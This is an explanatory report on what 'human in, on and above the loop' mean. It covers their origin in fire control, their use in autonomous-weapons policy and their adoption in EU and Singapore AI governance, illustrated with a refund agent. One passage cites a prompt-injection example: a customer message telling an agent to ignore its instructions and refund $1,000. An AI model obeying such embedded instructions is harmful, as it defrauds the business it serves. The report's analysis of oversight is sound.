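# In, On and Above the Loop: How the Labels Spread and What They Commit Organizations To

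## What in, on and above the loop mean

"In the loop", "on the loop" and "above the loop" describe a person's role when a machine makes decisions and acts on them. Roughly, a person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person above the loop sets limits and reviews the results later. The terms come from control engineering and the debate over autonomous weapons. Companies and governments now apply them to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or moving money, rather than only answering questions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe keeping a human in the loop as a common proposal for managing the risks of such agents. They doubt that this is simple, because long use of AI systems wears down the mental abilities people need to check them reliably.

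People mean very different things by these phrases. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) listed three possible readings of "humans in the loop": a person who gives a chatbot its instructions, a person who takes over at key moments, such as entering payment details, and a person who checks the finished work. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels examples while a system is learning and for a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator acts every few seconds, while the manager might go a year without intervening.

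### Control loops and information loops

A control loop is a circuit in which a system senses something, decides, acts, and then senses the result of its action. A household thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of the room and switches the heater on if the room is colder than the chosen temperature. It keeps measuring as the room warms, and switches the heater off when the room reaches that temperature. The circuit is a loop because the result of the action returns to the sensor. A boiler on a timer has no such loop, because it heats for a set time regardless of the room's temperature.

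A person can be part of a control loop. If a thermostat can only flash a light, and a tenant has to press a button before the heater comes on, the tenant is in the loop.

In ordinary English the phrase is weaker, and someone who says "keep me in the loop" usually wants news. The American Heritage idioms dictionary dates *in the loop* to the 1970s and defines it to cover both getting information and having a part in a decision. It explains the loop as a circle of people among whom "information or responsibility circulates", and much of the later confusion is between those two senses. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) separates them. A colleague who keeps you in the loop passes you information, and normally neither of you expects you to act on it. Someone in a control loop is expected by default to make decisions that change what the system does next. A tenant who gets a text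 message each time the heater comes on is in an information loop but has no part in controlling the heating.

The two senses are easy to confuse. A company can copy a manager into every automated email and truthfully say, in the office sense, that a human is in the loop. A customer who reads this will probably picture someone in control of the system. Wilson and colleagues, whose title is their name for flattering uses of the phrase, would prefer to drop the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems, since the outcome of a decision does not routinely flow back to where the information came from. They have a point, because heat reaches a thermostat whether or not anyone arranges it, but a customer whom a machine wrongly turns away may just give up, and then the machine receives no sign of the error. Organizations still use the labels, though, and one can give them workable meanings by tying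 them to a specific case.

### One refund agent, four arrangements

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes a refund, and sends the payment if it does.

The shop is invented, but companies can already buy this kind of software. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) announced that agents in Amazon's customer-service product could look up orders and process refunds "without requiring human intervention". PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported further additions to the same product line on November 30, 2026.

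With a clerk *in the loop*, the agent prepares the refund and the software holds the money until the clerk approves it. With a clerk *on the loop*, the agent pays customers by itself while the clerk watches the payments on a dashboard and can halt them. If the clerk goes home for the night, refunds wait until morning in the first arrangement but continue in the second. Baum and Laux make the same distinction when they compare the person in the loop to a gate that the process must pass through, and the person on the loop to a switch that can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself.

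This test also classifies some awkward cases. Suppose the agent announces each refund and pays it ten minutes later unless the clerk objects. The clerk is on the loop, even though this feels like approval, because the money goes out if the clerk does nothing. Or suppose the agent pays nothing until five o'clock, and the clerk spends the last hour of the day striking out bad refunds before the rest go out automatically. The clerk is again on the loop, despite the hours of delay, because the clerk can still intervene before the money leaves.

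A clerk who must approve every refund, and does so without reading any of them, is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition because no refund is paid without the clerk's click. For aircraft and spacecraft, Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, also require the system to act slowly enough for the person to know its state and evaluate what it recommends. Baum and Laux's definition has the practical advantage that an outsider can check it by looking at the software. Finding out whether the clerk is thinking takes different evidence. In this report, "in the loop" therefore means only that the system cannot complete the action until a person acts or approves.

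A manager *above the loop* sets a ceiling, say $200 per refund, reviews the results each month and answers for them, without watching the payments themselves. In *The agentic organization*, McKinsey uses the phrase for "strategic oversight", and expects compliance officers and leaders to define policies and monitor outliers where they once reviewed work line by line. The ceiling is the kind of control that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes, in which a person fixes the rules, the limits and the conditions for calling in a human before the agent starts, and the agent then plans and acts within them. The monthly review comes afterwards, so it can change next month's refunds but is too late to stop the ones under review.

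Baum and Laux have no separate category for "above the loop." They count both setting limits in advance and reviewing the system periodically as remote ways of being on the loop, because in both a person corrects a process that runs without them. They add that a limit set in advance counts as human involvement only if someone can see how the system behaves in use and revise the limit. That condition seems right, because a limit nobody can revise is just part of the system's design.

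Finally, people are *out of the loop* when the agent acts and no one can approve or stop the action in time. Hobbs and Li allow that a person may have given such a system some guidance at the start, so this category can overlap with *above the loop*. If the agent sends $150 to a fraudster, for example, the ceiling does not block the payment, and the manager learns of it at the end of the month, if at all. Both labels fit the facts of that payment, although "above the loop" sounds much better.

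Most real arrangements mix these kinds of oversight. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* gives "authorizing large refunds" as an example of an action that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. A shop that followed this advice might send every refund over $200 to a clerk and let the agent pay the rest. The clerk would be in the loop for large refunds and a manager would be above the loop for small ones, so no single label would fit the shop.

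### Where the loop begins and ends

People can also give the same arrangement opposite labels, depending on where they draw the loop. The discussion card *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, made for teams that develop AI for the UK Ministry of Defence, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds a target on the aircraft's radar, judges it hostile and launches the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop is the missile's guidance to its target.

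The refund agent's label also depends on what the loop covers. If the loop covers the shop's refund policy, and no change takes effect until the manager signs it, the manager is in the loop in the strictest sense. If it covers only a single payment, everyone at the shop is out of the loop. Both descriptions are accurate for the same software, so a shop that wants to reassure its customers can truthfully say that its manager is in the loop by choosing the wider one.

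One person can also have different labels for different decisions. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. For the braking, the driver can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand, like the manager who sets the refund ceiling. A label describes one person's relation to one decision, so it has no definite meaning for a whole product or company until someone names the decision.

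### Four things the labels leave unsaid

The first thing to ask about any of these labels is therefore which decision the person takes part in. The time the person has, the information they see and the authority they hold matter about as much. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) spells out what a label omits. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, wrote it for those institutions to assess themselves.

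A clerk who must approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks and no other duties. A clerk watching a dashboard has the time between when a refund appears on the screen and when the money leaves, which may be zero. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and a rule that people do no other tasks while overseeing a system.

The clerk might see the customer's message, the photograph of the kettle and the order history, or only an amount and a button. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a customer's message tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. A clerk who can read that message will spot the trick immediately, but one who sees only "$1,000, damaged goods, approve?" has very little information to judge by. Under the checklist, users should get a plain-language explanation of the reasoning behind each decision under review,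 along with the system's confidence score.

Authority is the easiest of the four to take for granted. It covers whether the clerk may refuse a refund that the agent recommends, whether the clerk may stop the agent altogether on a suspicion, and what happens to the clerk if the suspicion is wrong. Under the checklist, the task description states that operators can override the system, and a formal mechanism lets them halt all of it without fear of reprisal. The EDPS had already warned in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) against assuming that the people near a system have this power. One of its examples is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardize school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

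The law firm DLA Piper says of the checklist that a governance document may place a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person little time or information. Two problems tend to arise at that point. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Rubber-stamping is routine approval without an assessment that could change the result. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes European guidelines that describe it as approval "without any actual influence on the result".

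A shop that announces a human in, on or above the loop of its refunds therefore tells customers less than it seems to. How did phrases from control rooms and weapons policy end up in a shop's announcement? What would the shop have to build, staff and measure for each label to be true? Does the claim change the shop's legal duties or the customer's rights? When the label is vague, who is responsible for a bad refund: the clerk, the manager or the firm that sold the software? What did auditors and investigators find people doing when they compared such claims with daily practice?

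## From control engineering to weapons policy

The oldest of the labels, "human in the loop", comes from American military engineering of the 1950s, where it described a person who was more a part of the machine than a safeguard on it. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced the phrase through old reports and journals. The earliest uses they found concern fire control, the problem of keeping a weapon aimed at a moving target.

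### The operator as an amplifier

An engineer who designs a control loop wants an equation for every part of it, to calculate whether the whole will settle on the target or keep swinging past it. A motor or an amplifier has a fixed equation, but a human operator does not, because people adjust to the equipment in front of them. Birmingham and Taylor, in a 1954 paper that Anderson and Fort quote at length, called this adaptability "a great boon to the control designer", since a good operator makes up for a bad design. But it also spoiled the calculation, because an equation that fitted an operator at one machine was useless for the same operator at another.

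Their answer was to leave the operator as little to do as possible. A control system works best, they wrote, when the human's task is "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". An amplifier multiplies its input by a fixed number. An operator doing the same job sees that the sight is two degrees off the target and moves the control by, say, three times that amount, without judging how quickly the gap is growing. According to Anderson and Fort, Birmingham wanted machinery to replace people wherever it could, but if a machine needed someone nearby anyway to watch it for safety, that person might as well do any task they could do more efficiently than a mechanical part.

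In 1954 engineers already thought of the human as both a component and a monitor, but when they talked about loops they meant the component. The phrase has since nearly reversed its meaning. A company that advertises a human in the loop is promising judgment. Birmingham and Taylor hoped to design that judgment out, so the refund clerk who approves every payment without reading it comes quite close to their ideal.

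The exact phrase appears in print in 1958, in a progress report from the Naval Research Laboratory, where Birmingham had worked on several projects. In 1963 Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo program, listed its opposite, "man out of the loop", among the catchphrases of the day and remarked that the question was often semantic. Two years later, according to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), M. J. Pedelty reviewed artificial intelligence for NASA and sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without one.

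Other fields then borrowed the phrase. Anderson and Fort found that it referred in 1985 to a hidden operator who did part of an automated system's work, in 1988 to simulations with human participants, and in 1993 to people who train a machine-learning algorithm. Another writer in 1993 used it for any human involvement. The annotator and the hiring manager whom Baum and Laux contrast are both called "in the loop" because the phrase had acquired different uses.

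### How far an archive search can reach

Anderson and Fort searched by hand for combinations such as "human in the loop" and "the loop", first in the Internet Archive, a free library of scanned documents, and then in Google Scholar. Finding a phrase this way proves that it existed by a certain date, but not that nobody used it earlier, because many old reports remain unscanned or secret and conversations among engineers left no documents. Anderson and Fort accept this, and they think people were saying something like "human in the loop" by the mid-1940s, partly because a 1948 text already uses "components in the loop".

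Their dates for "on the loop" show the problem more clearly. The earliest use they found is in a 2000 paper by McLaughlin and colleagues on haptic devices that let visitors to a virtual museum feel the surface of an exhibit. The visitor is once again the unpredictable part of the loop that software has to compensate for, and nobody supervises anything. Anderson and Fort suspect that "on" comes from having one's hands on the object. The earliest source they found for the sense of a person watching a process is a 2011 paper on planning drone missions, but the US Air Force had used the phrase that way in 2009.

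They also treat the museum sense as the original, which later writers partly lost. There is little evidence for this. Nothing links the Air Force's planners to research on virtual museums, and two groups could easily have picked the same short preposition independently.

### From "in" to "on"

By the 2000s, "in the loop" had taken on a moral meaning in debates about weapons. DiNapoli quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who argued that the law of armed conflict expects a person to make the last assessment before a strike. For that reason, Burridge wrote, armed forces could not take "those who wrestle with ambiguity" out of the loop. His reason for keeping people there was the same human variability that Birmingham and Taylor had seen as a defect half a century earlier.

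The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) described combat as an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an idea from the American fighter pilot John Boyd. For a drone crew, observing might mean seeing a truck on a camera. Orienting means working out whose truck it is and who is standing nearby. The crew then decides whether to fire, acts on the decision, and starts again by observing the result. A side that gets through the loop faster can act while its opponent is still trying to understand the situation.

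Engineers had put people in control loops before anyone spoke of Boyd's OODA loop, as DiNapoli notes, but many military writers now treat the two as the same thing. This helps to explain why "human in the loop" came to sound like a promise that a person would make the decision, as someone does in the OODA loop, even though the human in a control loop may be only a link between a sight and a gun.

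The Air Force planners wrote that computers were going from supporting people to taking part in every step of that cycle, and that by 2047 machines would finish a cycle in micro- or nanoseconds. At one microsecond per cycle, a machine would complete 500,000 cycles in the half second that a person might need to react. Waiting for a person to approve each cycle would eliminate that speed advantage. The planners therefore predicted that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". They also hoped to have each operator control several aircraft, which they expected to cut the staff needed for flights to and from the mission area by up to 40%. They still described that step as having a "man in the loop".

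Under the Air Force's proposal, people would keep the power to override an aircraft, or to change its level of autonomy, "instantaneously during the mission". Changing the level is the broader power. A commander might, for instance, let an aircraft choose its own route on the way out and then require a person's approval before it fired. The planners compared this to the rules of engagement that commanders already set for their troops. They also said political and military leaders would have to resolve the legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for mistakes, before lethal autonomy was allowed.

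The promised speed limits the promised override. A person can change the settings of a mission that lasts hours but cannot override a decision that takes a microsecond, because it is over before anyone sees it. That person is on the loop for the mission as a whole but out of the loop for each of the machine's fast decisions.

### Three kinds of weapon and a directive without loops

*Losing Humanity*, published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in November 2012, quoted the Air Force's prediction as a sign of where armies were heading. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and sorted robotic weapons into three categories. An in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects its own targets and fires while an operator watches and can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires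 without any human input. DiNapoli was still citing these definitions in 2026.

Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if people were out of the loop, and also if the person on the loop supervised it so little that they might as well be out. Its examples of existing weapons show why. The C-RAM is a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at a military base. According to a US Army publication, an operator certifies each target, but the military writer Peter W. Singer put the time for vetoing the gun's decision at half a second. The label for South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, which watches the border with the North, could depend on its mode. The robot could not fire without a human command when Human Rights Watch was writing, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself.

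Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, on November 21, 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. As the Federation of American Scientists reported the following week, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. In Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, the organization set the two vocabularies side by side:

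| What the weapon does | Human Rights Watch's term | The directive's term |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks targets, or types of target, that a person has selected | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Selects targets and attacks while an operator can stop it | Human on the loop | Human-supervised autonomous |
| Selects targets and attacks without human input | Human out of the loop | Autonomous |

The categories match less closely than the table suggests, because the Pentagon's "autonomous" also includes the supervised weapons in the middle row. The Pentagon classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target once the weapon is active, while Human Rights Watch classifies them mainly by whether a person has a real chance to approve or stop the attack.

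The directive requires developers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 update, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional. He takes the requirement to mean that a person makes an informed decision before any use of force and is accountable for it, but need not approve each shot.

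The 2023 revision kept this wording. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, described the new text as the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and was meant to clarify the existing policy for people inside and outside the Pentagon.

### A requirement that nobody wrote

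The policy needed to be clearer. Human Rights Watch said in a 2013 press release that the directive, for now, "requires a human being to be 'in-the-loop'" for decisions about lethal force. Its review of the directive repeated the claim.

The organization's conclusion is understandable, because the 2012 text seemed to prohibit lethal weapons that searched for their own targets. Without special approval, it allowed semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person had selected. It also allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. All other autonomous weapons could, without special approval, use only nonlethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, and only against equipment.

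But the directive also set out how to get such a weapon approved. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to agree, once before formal development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch, in the same release, criticized this procedure as a loophole. Horowitz reads it as proof that the policy prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. He is right about the text, since a rule that officials can lift through a standard review is not a ban. Human Rights Watch's wording was also wrong by its own definitions, because the defensive guns that the directive allowed without special approval have a person on the loop rather than in it when they fire automatically.

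For years, officials wrongly said that Pentagon policy would always keep a human in the loop. In Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), a regular speaker at defense conferences reports having lost count of the times an official gave the audience this assurance, and writes that it "is not now, nor has it ever been" the policy. A later article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, quotes a deputy secretary of defense as saying, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." The article then restates this as a policy of keeping a human in the loop, which is a much stronger commitment, since a commander can be responsible for a missile that nobody can recall.

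Some statements that look like the same error may have been accurate. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". The Pentagon's announcement referred to rules of engagement, the orders about when forces may fire, which commanders can make much stricter than the directive. Other officials were arguing for less human involvement. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who ran the defense of North American airspace, told senators in 2020 that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to act quickly enough. In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli collects all three statements, which listeners could reasonably have taken to describe three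 different American policies.

The confusion had practical effects. Lawfare reported that some leaders in the department saw the directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. Horowitz says that many people inside the Pentagon believed the policy banned autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the department was secretly stockpiling them.

### The case against the labels

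Several people with experience of the Pentagon now want it to stop using the loop labels. Joseph Chapa, a defense official, asked for this in the title of his 2024 essay, *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"*. Horowitz made the same request in 2025, and DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, did so in 2026. Horowitz has a practical reason, because he thinks belief in a requirement that does not exist is slowing down weapons the military needs.

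His best example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that Navy ships have carried since 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft at close range. A person normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than the operator can track, the operator switches the gun to automatic, and it selects and fires at targets faster than any human could. The operator is in the loop for the decision to switch modes but, at best, on the loop for each shot after that. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015 that people controlling such defenses may act too late to prevent a wrong attack, although they can stop the system from making another. Horowitz prefers to describe what people do with the Phalanx. A commander authorizes its use, an operator decides when to switch it to automatic, and both exercise judgment.

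The missile in the British discussion card raises the same difficulty, since the pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the flight. Horowitz imagines a successor that would use AI to look for a target after launch, in a place where enemy jamming would keep anyone from overruling it. He argues that it would differ little from today's radar-guided missiles, because a commander would still authorize force and a pilot would still choose to fire, and only the seeker would be more advanced. This seems to overlook a change in what the pilot approves. When a pilot has picked out one hostile aircraft, a seeker error means that the missile misses it or hits something else. A pilot who leaves that choice to the seeker approves only a kind of target and an area of sky, and has to rely on the software to distinguish a bomber from an airliner. Horowitz would answer that testing must show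 the missile can do this before anyone fields it.

Chapa objected that a person's place depends on where one draws the loop. According to DiNapoli's summary, he argued that the same swarm of drones could count as in-the-loop, on-the-loop or out-of-the-loop. The *Providence* essay makes the same objection, and adds that the labels are ambiguous "unless we are careful to define which loop we have in mind". The objection is valid, but naming the decision in question mostly resolves it.

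DiNapoli's other objections are harder to answer. The labels set no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, so they apply equally whether the human is "awake or asleep at the switch". They also draw attention to the operator and away from everyone who acted earlier. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's first report blamed the crew's complacency and poor knowledge of their equipment. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the backup mode the crew was using, other stations on the ship could take over the steering unilaterally. Many people were in the loop, but some of those who caused the accident had finished their work before the ship sailed with the new system.

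Software that helps to choose targets creates a similar blind spot. DiNapoli describes three systems that the US military tested in 2020. One combined data from many sources, another recognized threats and produced their coordinates, and a third paired the targets with weapons. A soldier who then gives the order to fire is in the loop by any definition, even though software has identified the target, located it and proposed a weapon to use against it. Directive 3000.09 did not apply to these systems because they are not weapons.

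Chapa and the *Providence* essay object to the metaphor itself, and DiNapoli agrees. They argue that talking about a human in a machine's loop means starting with the machine's task and then finding a place for a person. They would rather define the human's task first and then ask where a machine could help. That would reverse the approach of 1954, when engineers fitted the operator to the equations.

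### Judgment, control or attention

The critics disagree about what should replace the loop. Horowitz wants officials to talk about human judgment and responsibility. DiNapoli prefers "meaningful human control", which entered the international debate through a 2014 briefing paper by the campaign group Article 36. The group argued that a human's presence is not enough, because a person who presses a fire button each time a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not meaningfully control the weapon.

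The US government has consistently opposed the phrase. Horowitz explains that it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons allow, let alone unguided ones. A gunner cannot call back an artillery shell, and few people think firing one is forbidden.

DiNapoli tries to keep the standard by loosening it. He compares four proposed definitions, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Center for a New American Security, Article 36 and the Red Cross. All but the Center's require that a person be able to intervene, and he drops that condition because armed forces already use weapons that don't meet it. In his version, control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control at one stage requires more at another. He compares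 the designer to a father who lets his own child walk ahead toward a road because he has spent years teaching the child to stop, but stays within reach of a neighbor's child.

With that change, Horowitz's missile could pass DiNapoli's test, and the two would disagree mainly over DiNapoli's insistence on understanding how a system works. He imagines an analyst who asks an AI system for ten priority targets. If even the developers do not understand how the system arrives at its list, he says, nobody has meaningful control over it, however carefully the analyst words the request. DiNapoli still uses some of the old vocabulary, describing his operator as roughly a human in the loop and his supervisor as a human on the loop.

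Both replacements can be criticized as vague, just as their supporters criticize the loop. In 2013 Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would be exercising an "appropriate" level of judgment, which the directive does not specify. Holland Michel (2026) similarly criticizes "meaningful" in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*. He writes that for some governments and campaigners the word implies a hand on the trigger, while for others an engineer exercises control by writing the targeting code years earlier. He also finds the term too passive, since an operator could have a kill switch, and so the means of control, without ever intending to use it.

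DiNapoli replies that law often relies on vague standards, which gain meaning through practice over time. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, and the laws of war oblige armies to take "all feasible precautions". This is a fair defense of vague words in general, but judges have had thousands of cases to work out what is reasonable, and states have had no comparable forum for autonomous weapons. They have discussed the subject for more than a dozen years under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and Holland Michel thinks the arguments have left "meaningful" with less meaning than before. Even so, forty-two states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles instead refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

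Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful", so that the user of a weapon must be present, conscious and undistracted. The weapon's interface could help, for example by making the user check other sources for civilians nearby before approving an attack. He admits that it may be too late to change the term. His proposal addresses the sleeping operator, a case the loop labels don't cover, but it is hard to apply to the Phalanx. Nobody can think carefully about each of a dozen incoming missiles, so the operator would have to be mindful when deciding to switch the gun to automatic. Checking that the person clicking is paying attention is also much harder than checking that the software waits for a click.

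### The nuclear exception

American policy does use the phrase for nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove that human. Air Force planners had singled out nuclear weapons as early as 2009, warning that autonomous nuclear strikes might become feasible before anyone had developed the safeguards.

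Horowitz finds the wording awkward even here, but thinks it arguably makes sense given how destructive the weapons are. The wording also works better here than usual because the promise specifies the decision, which is the president's, and covers both the information that reaches the president and the order that goes out. Speed is also a weaker argument for removing people, because a mistaken launch would be so much worse than a slow one. The promise is still somewhat vague, because the government did not list which actions are "critical". For example, filtering radar signals in an early-warning program before an officer sees them might or might not count.

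### The rewrite of 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted when he demanded to know how the Pentagon would protect troops and civilians. Gallego warned against any change that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

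The order came during a public fight over the same question. In February and March the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A contract clause about "fully autonomous weapons" is only as clear as the definition of that term, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) had observed in March that international forums still had not agreed on a definition.

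Analysts disagreed about how far the rewrite should go. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions. CSIS's analysts wanted to treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon in its own right, which would extend the directive to the kind of targeting systems DiNapoli says it missed.

Members of Congress meanwhile tried to put parts of the policy into law. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is a bill on the design and safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Provisions in the annual defense bill would make some of the directive's testing rules binding and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The defense bill also refers to human judgment but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*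 points out, does not specify what that judgment would look like.

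## How the labels reached companies

The labels companies use for human oversight come partly from the military. "In the loop" comes from work on aiming guns, and Air Force planners were describing supervisors as "on the loop" by 2009. But the European Union and Singapore each published definitions for ordinary businesses in 2019, and neither cited weapons policy for those definitions. Companies also use a sense from machine learning, in which the human in the loop labels data, and one that resembles aviation, in which a pilot is in command of an aircraft.

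A shared phrase is weak evidence of borrowing, because two writers can both pick it up from general use. The evidence is much stronger when the later writer credits the earlier one, repeats the same examples, or worked on both texts. By that standard, a few of the links between earlier texts and companies' use of the labels are well documented, but most are only plausible.

### Human in command

The civilian history of "human in command", one of the EU's labels, starts with *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion that the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) adopted on May 31, 2017. The committee advises EU lawmakers on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. Catelijne Muller, who was responsible for the opinion, belonged to the committee's Workers' Group. In the EESC's press release, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, she called for an approach in which "machines remain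 machines and people retain control over these machines at all times".

Muller meant that people should have technical control over AI and also decide "if, when and how AI is used", including which jobs and medical decisions to hand over to it. An approval button does not let them make those decisions. A clerk who can refuse every refund still has no say in whether the shop replaces the other clerks with an agent. It makes sense that a workers' representative wanted a term for the larger decision.

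The committee repeated its demand in a position paper, EESC (2019), in January. In April the term appeared in the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up the year before. Muller also belonged to that group, so this is one of the clearest cases of a label passing from one organization to another. The phrase also resembles "pilot in command", the aviation term for the person with final authority over a flight. But the committee's press release does not mention aircraft, and the likeness may be a coincidence.

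### The European definitions

The expert group presented the final text of the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on April 8, 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines list human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command as ways to achieve proper oversight. The Commission defined all three the same day in a footnote to its own policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

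A human in the loop intervenes "in every decision cycle of the system", which the Commission called "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it once it is running. A human in command can oversee everything the system does, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. That includes deciding not to use it, or making sure that someone can override its decisions.

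In the refund shop, the owner who decides whether software should issue refunds at all is in command. Consultancies use "above the loop" for a different role, that of a manager who normally accepts the decision to use the agent and sets its limits.

Read literally, the definition of "on the loop" requires the power to intervene only during design. Once the agent is making payments to customers, monitoring is enough, so a clerk who can watch the payments but not stop them would qualify. The Air Force's supervisor, by contrast, could override the aircraft. The Commission mentions overriding decisions only under "in command".

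"In the loop" has two European definitions. The expert group defined it as the "capability for human intervention" in every decision cycle, while the Commission's footnote omits "capability for". A clerk who could block any refund but lets them all go out without intervening meets the group's definition but not the Commission's. The omission was probably just an edit, but the longer version covers what most other writers call being on the loop.

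The guidelines were voluntary, so these definitions bound nobody. The Commission did attach one useful principle to them: the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A shop that runs its agent without a clerk present should therefore test it more thoroughly beforehand, though the Commission did not suggest how much more. In July 2020 the expert group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for developers and organizations that deploy AI, which gave companies a practical reason to read them.

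Later writers simplified the definitions. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the legal portal In Principle, credits the guidelines for its three models but reduces "on the loop" to "ongoing monitoring" and doesn't mention design. ML6, an AI company, uses the same three names for "modes" that it says have "emerged across the field". ML6 defines in the loop as mandatory approval, and on the loop as someone watching in real time who can intervene. This wording is clearer than the original, and it gives the person on the loop the power to stop things. ML6's account also suggests that the labels developed without a particular source, although "human in command" has an identifiable history. ML6 probably got that term from the EU, directly or indirectly, but only In Principle acknowledges the borrowing.

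### Singapore redefines "over the loop"

Singapore launched its first *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* in Davos on January 23, 2019, about eleven weeks before the EU's final text. It set out three models for businesses: in, out of and over the loop.

Singapore's model has a strict definition of "in the loop". The AI system only recommends, and "decisions cannot be exercised without affirmative actions by the human". The system must also give the person enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weights. The example is a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses and then makes the final one. A software approval step that shows a refund clerk only an amount and a button would not meet this definition.

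Out of the loop meant the AI had full control, with no option for a human to override it. Over the loop meant a person could "adjust parameters during the execution of the algorithm". The framework gave the example of a driver using a GPS, who picks one of several suggested routes and can change the settings on the way if there is traffic.

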